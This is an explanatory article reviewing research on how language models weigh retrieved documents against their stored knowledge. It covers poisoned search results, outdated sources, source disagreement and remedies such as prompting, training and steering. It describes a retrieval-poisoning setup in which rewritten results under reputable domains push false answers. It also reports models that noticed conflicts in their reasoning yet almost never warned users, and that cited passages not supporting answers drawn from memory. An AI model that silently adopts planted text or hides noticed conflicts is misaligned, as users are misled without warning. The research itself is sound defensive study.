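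Dutta and colleagues also tried an automatic remedy on Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Whenever a model reversed its answer, the system asked it the question twice more, in fresh conversations and with different wording, and used the new answer if both attempts agreed. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But in 200 other cases where the user's correction was right, correct final answers fell from 163 to zero because the fresh conversations did not contain the correction.

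## What happens in systems that retrieve documents?

Models that search for documents follow false results more often than they should, but they also use true ones well. When Yang and colleagues put false answers into web search results, four advanced models no longer gave between 33% and 40% of the answers they had gotten right. With true results, six other models answered 94% of the questions correctly, compared with about 53% without a search. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on which documents reach the model and what those documents still show about their source and date.

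### Before the model reads anything

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, asked Google how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage and got pages from different times that gave the number as 35, 37 and 38. Someone with all three pages open could compare their dates, but a model often can't, because the system may have dropped the dates before passing the text to the model.

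The system first needs a search query. It may use the question itself or have the model write one. If the query leaves out a detail, such as the year the user asked about, that detail can't affect what the search finds.

The search engine then returns a list of results, usually with a title, an address and a short extract. Google supplied publication dates for only some of the pages in Cattan's study, and the search tool in Yang's study had no separate date field. Extracts also leave out context. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", they gave the seemingly contradictory dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the years belonged to different events, such as the first car releases, so Cattan and colleagues fetched the full pages instead of relying on the extracts.

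Whole pages are often too long for the context, so the system cuts them into passages and ranks them by how well they match the query. An author's name, a date or a correction at the top of the page can end up in a different passage from the claim it applies to. Ranking by relevance doesn't solve this problem, because an outdated page can match the query as well as a current one.

Finally, the system keeps the top-ranked passages. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gathered up to 40 passages per claim for one dataset and kept at most five per claim for a smaller dataset. If all five passages give the figure as 37, the model receives no conflicting passages. The five may also be copies of one report, and the model can give them more weight than they deserve.

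After the system retrieves the passages, the model reads them and answers. Unlike a witness's memory, a retrieved passage may have had a label showing its source until the system removed it.

### When all the search results are false

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models on 418 questions from a set that its makers update as answers change. The models wrote their own search queries and could search repeatedly. Another model rewrote the search results to support a false answer before the tested models saw them. It kept the original web domains, so a false claim could appear under a reputable site's address.

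The false answers came in three kinds, and the plausible ones did by far the most damage. These are the averages for the question about Germany's chancellor and the other 417:

| False answer | Example | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once true, or easily confused with the truth | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Invented name or absurd number | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |
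| Answer to an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |

The override rate for plausible answers ranged from 21.3% in Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% in GPT-5.4 nano. Without a search, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. Several switched to Albert II, a monkey that had reached space earlier but had not orbited the Earth.

The researchers also gave 90 of the questions to four more capable models, using only plausible false answers:

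| Model | Correct without a search | Adoption rate | Override rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% (23.5–50.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% (13.6–54.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% (25.6–54.3%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% (23.8–46.8%) |

The intervals are far too wide to rank the models. Grok received the false answer on all 90 questions and gave up 22 of its 63 correct answers. Sonnet received it on only 54, so its estimate rests on even fewer cases. Each model also had only one attempt at each question without a search, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

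Even so, these rates are well below those Jeripity Venkata found with single false sentences, which were about more obscure facts. With a web search, the user also clearly wants to know what is true.

The search test is harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the rewriting covered every result that bore on the answer. A model that searched again to check found the same falsehood, whereas real results are rarely so uniform. The models also used a commercial search service called Tavily rather than the companies' public assistants, so the table doesn't show how often those assistants mislead people. Direct evidence on deployed assistants is limited and old. A 2023 study by Liu and co-workers found that only about half of the sentences produced by generative search engines were fully supported by their citations, but it doesn't show how many of the rest resulted from a conflict with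 stored knowledge.

Users would rarely have known that anything was wrong. In the main experiment, only 5.3% of the search answers that contained the false information came with a warning, and a single model, Muse Glimmer, supplied three-quarters of those warnings. The models had sometimes noticed a problem, though. Two Qwen models that show their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of the runs in which they adopted the false answer. They warned the user once in 1,401 runs. (Some of the conflicts they mentioned may have been about formatting or another detail.)

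For some tools, how a model receives false information affects whether it adopts it. Yang and colleagues also gave models false output from an arithmetic program. Six models adopted the wrong number 40.2% of the time when they had run the program themselves, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output, presumably because they redid the sum. For web search, the two rates were similar (75.4% and 77.4%), perhaps because a model can't work out a fact such as who is chancellor by calculation.

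### Outdated and planted documents

A text can be false because it is out of date, even if its author was honest. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the official answer had changed. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after a certain kind of heart attack, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice.

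The researchers gave each model the old recommendation with its year, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without seeing it. One Llama model gave up 30% of its correct answers and one Qwen model gave up 37%, though these rates come from only 53 and 51 questions. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their stored knowledge. GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers, but that test probably included the same instruction.

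The models also saw each "document" only as a one-line statement of the recommendation, without the surrounding text in the original that might have hinted at its age.

In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old recommendation the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, from before the rule changed to after. The models' answers shifted only modestly. When the prompt also said when the recommendation stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. This is reasonable, because a page from 2015 may still be right, and only an expiry date shows whether it is.

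Few web pages carry an expiry date, but systems that keep notes about a user can mark an old fact as replaced when they store a new one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends this after finding that two Qwen models sometimes chose an obsolete fact even when the context also contained its correction.

People can also plant pages in the hope that a search system will find them and repeat their claims. A planted page that reaches the model works like any other false text, but its author can choose plausible claims and fluent wording. Experiments with altered documents can overstate how much of a model's knowledge the documents override. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from its context and then tampered with that context. The paper acknowledges that the false text wasn't overriding what the model knew, because the model wasn't allowed to use anything but the context.

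### When genuine sources disagree

An override rate treats one answer as right and the other as wrong. Real sources often disagree in ways that call for something else. Cattan and colleagues had trained annotators read an average of nine search results for each of 458 queries and sort the disagreements into types:

| Type | Example | What the model should do | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The Titanic sailed on "10th April 1912" or in "April 1912" | Answer directly | 161 |
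| Complementary answers | The biggest airport by area or by passengers | Combine the answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Prefer the newest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | The wrong release date for a television season | Ignore the false source | 5 |

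Only five cases were misinformation, the type of conflict that most experiments on models study. Outdated information was 12 times as common. The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so these counts don't show how often each type occurs in ordinary searches. But the top results of a major search engine probably contain more outdated information than misinformation.

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash included the right answer 91% of the time on questions that had only one. On questions with conflicting opinions, it responded appropriately only 36.2% of the time. When it failed, it often gave only one side or leaned heavily towards it. When the prompt stated the type of conflict, the figure rose to 87.9%. The model could evidently write a balanced answer but often failed to identify that a question needed one.

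A real system has to work out the type for itself. When Gemini did this as a separate first step, it handled 73.3% of the conflicting opinions appropriately. On questions without a conflict, its score slipped from 78.4% to 74.7%, so looking for disagreement may have led it to report some that wasn't there. (Another model did the scoring and agreed with people 89% of the time, so a difference of four points may mean little.)

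Even telling Gemini the type raised its score for outdated information and misinformation together only from 74.2% to 80.3%. Knowing that one source is old doesn't always reveal which one.

### Do results from invented texts hold for real ones?

Most experiments on override rates use texts that researchers or models wrote for the experiment. Hagström and colleagues compared two such collections with DRUID, a dataset they built from 1,329 claims on fact-checking sites and passages that an automated search found on the web. Paid annotators judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or left it open.

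Half of the passages in DRUID did not clearly settle the claim, which almost never happens in invented texts. Conflicts with stored knowledge were also less common. Llama 3.1 8B's stored knowledge conflicted with 97% of the supporting texts in one artificial dataset, 71% of the refuting texts in the other, and 58% of the supporting passages in DRUID. A rate of 58% is not "rare", Augenstein's word for such conflicts, but the word fits better when the many passages that take no clear position are included.

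To measure how much a passage influenced a model, the researchers recorded the probabilities of "True", "False" and "None" with and without it. They divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, then averaged the three results, counting a change as positive if it agreed with the passage. Suppose a model assigns a claim probabilities of 70% for "True", 20% for "False" and 10% for "None", and after a refuting passage these become 35%, 60% and 5%. "False" has gained 40 of a possible 80 points, and the other two have each fallen by half, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from the passage's position.

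On the artificial datasets, models used supporting texts heavily and often moved away from refuting ones. On DRUID, they rarely moved away from a passage, and supporting passages influenced them less than in the artificial datasets. Models in some earlier work may therefore have seemed resistant to contrary texts partly because the texts were odd, as Xie and colleagues suspected.

Other effects only partly carried over. Longer refuting texts had less influence on Llama in DRUID and in one of the artificial datasets. In that artificial dataset, supporting texts that shared more words with the claim had more influence, but this link was weak in DRUID. References to outside sources made little difference in either. The best predictor of influence was a passage's source, since models followed refuting passages from fact-checking sites more readily. The researchers suggest that these articles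 are direct and give several arguments, so the models may have been responding to the writing rather than the site's reputation.

DRUID doesn't overturn the experiments on coherent text, repetition or stated expertise. It tested only two older models, and it measured correlations, so a feature that varies along with many others could have a real effect that DRUID can't isolate. But it suggests that an effect measured by changing one feature of an invented text will be hard to see among the many differences between real web pages.

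### When the text is right and the model ignores it

A model can also repeat a stored answer that is wrong or out of date. Wu and colleagues consider both this and the opposite error significant problems. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory when the retrieved documents give a different answer. They took a date or other value that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, changed it throughout the passages and asked again. A model that still gave the original value must have used its memory.

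The rate was 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 8.2% at 7 billion parameters and 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, at 15.7%. The rates were about twice as high in the researchers' first attempt because they had left the original value in the passages' titles, where some models read it.

The changed values were false, so a model that kept the original was correct. The test still shows what might happen with a real update, because a model has no certain way to distinguish a real update from a false change. The most relevant figures come from changes of two to five years, which look like ordinary corrections. For these, the 7-billion-parameter model kept its own value 4.6% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter model 8.5%. For changes of more than a century, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%, but a change that large is a good reason to doubt the new value.

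These rates can't be compared directly with override rates, because Abbas and colleagues didn't check whether a model could answer without the passages. The smallest model probably had the lowest rate partly because it had the fewest stored answers to keep. A model's rate must be higher for facts it knows.

Users have trouble catching such answers. In the four models that cited sources reliably, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same share as answers from the passages. The cited passage never supported the answer from memory, because it no longer contained the original value. A standard automatic checker did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. The researchers attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers from memory. But no passage in this test agreed with those answers, so the checker must also have been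 bad at noticing a changed date.

About a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers included both the passage's value and the one from the model's stored knowledge, with a warning that the source looked wrong. These answers were more useful because a user could check which value was correct.

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), five models readily updated their answers from real documents, but they were less likely to do so if their wrong answer also appeared in the text. This can be a problem for retrieval systems because an article about a new chancellor will often name the previous one, who may be the model's old answer.

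A system can also lose a correct answer when the search finds nothing useful. In *In RAG We Trust?*, a model told to answer only from its context was about six percentage points less accurate with unaltered search results than with no documents. It answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory when asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, but said it had too little information when given the retrieved passages. When the passages were true but irrelevant, it declined to answer all 147 times. The instruction kept the model from using its stored knowledge, as in Canedo's experiment. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) also found that some models often lost correct answers once retrieval began, while others rarely did.

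Current models usually seem to accept correct search results. The six models in Yang's study got about 47% of the questions wrong on their own and 6% wrong when given correct search results. Even if all the remaining errors were on questions the models had missed before, the results corrected nearly nine in ten of the original errors.

### When following the text pays

Always following the retrieved text would eliminate the second failure but make the first as bad as possible. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the text is right when it conflicts with the model's stored knowledge.

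Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions. On 200 of them, the retrieved text and the stored answer disagree, and exactly one is right. The table compares three invented systems on those 200 questions. The selective system accepts 95% of the correct texts and 60% of the incorrect ones.

| Text right in | Always follow the text | Always keep the stored answer | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of conflicts | 180 correct | 20 correct | 179 correct |
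| 80% | 160 | 40 | 168 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 113 |

In the 80% row, for example, 160 texts are right and 40 are wrong. The selective system accepts 152 of the right ones and rejects 16 of the wrong ones, for a total of 168 correct decisions. It does better than always following the text when the text is right in less than about 89% of conflicts. Above that, it rejects more right texts than wrong ones.

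*Astute RAG* (2024) found that when retrieved text conflicted with the model's own knowledge, the text was right 52.6% of the time and the model 47.4%, on questions from four datasets with ten retrieved passages each. Always following the text in these conflicts would have been little better than choosing at random. These shares depend heavily on the questions, though. The text will nearly always be the better source for events after the model's training, but it is probably wrong when it contradicts a well-known fact that doesn't change.

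### Choosing between the two answers

*Astute RAG* describes a method that tries to choose between the model's stored knowledge and retrieved documents case by case. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model first writes out its stored knowledge about the question, before it receives any documents. It then labels each passage as its own or as retrieved, and groups and condenses the passages over several rounds. Finally, it writes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable one based on the source, how many passages agree, how thorough they are and its own confidence.

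This keeps the labels that other systems lose and prevents the documents from shaping the model's account of its own knowledge, but it requires several rounds of generation for each question. Two of its criteria are weak, because agreement may come from copies and a model's confidence is often misplaced. The simpler comparison of probabilities that Wu and colleagues tested led GPT-4o to reject more correct documents.

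Prompts offer smaller gains. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge. The adoption rate for false answers fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with true results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Even if every false answer avoided became a correct one, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if at least 30% of searches returned false results. Telling the models to search further when results conflicted with what they knew lowered adoption less, to 70.0%, but without reducing accuracy. This second instruction might work better in practice, because further searches in the experiment could only return more false results.

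A search provider could also attach a reliability label to each result. On average, the models adopted false results 70.3% of the time when they were labeled "Low" and 74.9% of the time when they were labeled "High". As in the tests of stated accuracy, the models gave a source's reliability far less weight than it deserved.

### Training and steering

Developers can train a model on pairs of responses to the same false result, rewarding the one that resists it over the one that adopts it. In Yang's experiments, this lowered adoption in all three models tested, but only by 1.1 to 4.7 percentage points, and accuracy with true results fell by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Training only on examples of successful resistance raised adoption in two of the three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, where it rose from 68.8% to 78.6%. The training runs were fairly small, so a large developer might get better results.

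A different approach changes the model's internal state while it answers. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* begins with questions that a model answers correctly alone and wrongly after a contradicting passage. The researchers record the internal state at the last token in both situations, at the layer where the two differ most. They subtract the average state with the passage from the average state without it, which gives a direction *v*. When the model later answers a new question, they change its state *h* at that layer:

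new *h* = *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards its stored answer, and a negative α pushes it towards the text. On one set of conflicts, a positive α raised the share of stored answers in Llama 3.1 8B from 33.7% to 56.8%. A negative α raised the share of text-based answers from 49.4% to 55.5%.

The same direction also improved scores on retrieval tasks, but these gains need careful interpretation because they were larger on a test that supplies deliberately false evidence and rewards the model for following it. On that test, pushing four models towards the text raised their scores by 5 to 20 percentage points. On another test, which uses passages from real searches, the gains were only 1.1 to 2.5 points.

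Steering also reduced accuracy when there was no conflict. On questions that the model had answered perfectly without a contradicting text, accuracy fell to between 81% and 98% when steered towards stored knowledge, and to between 86% and 92% when steered towards the text. Steering moves a model between the first two columns of the invented example. It makes the model rely more on one source whether or not that source is right, so a separate method is still needed to choose the source. Steering also requires access to the model's internal state, which users of a commercial model's public interface don't have.
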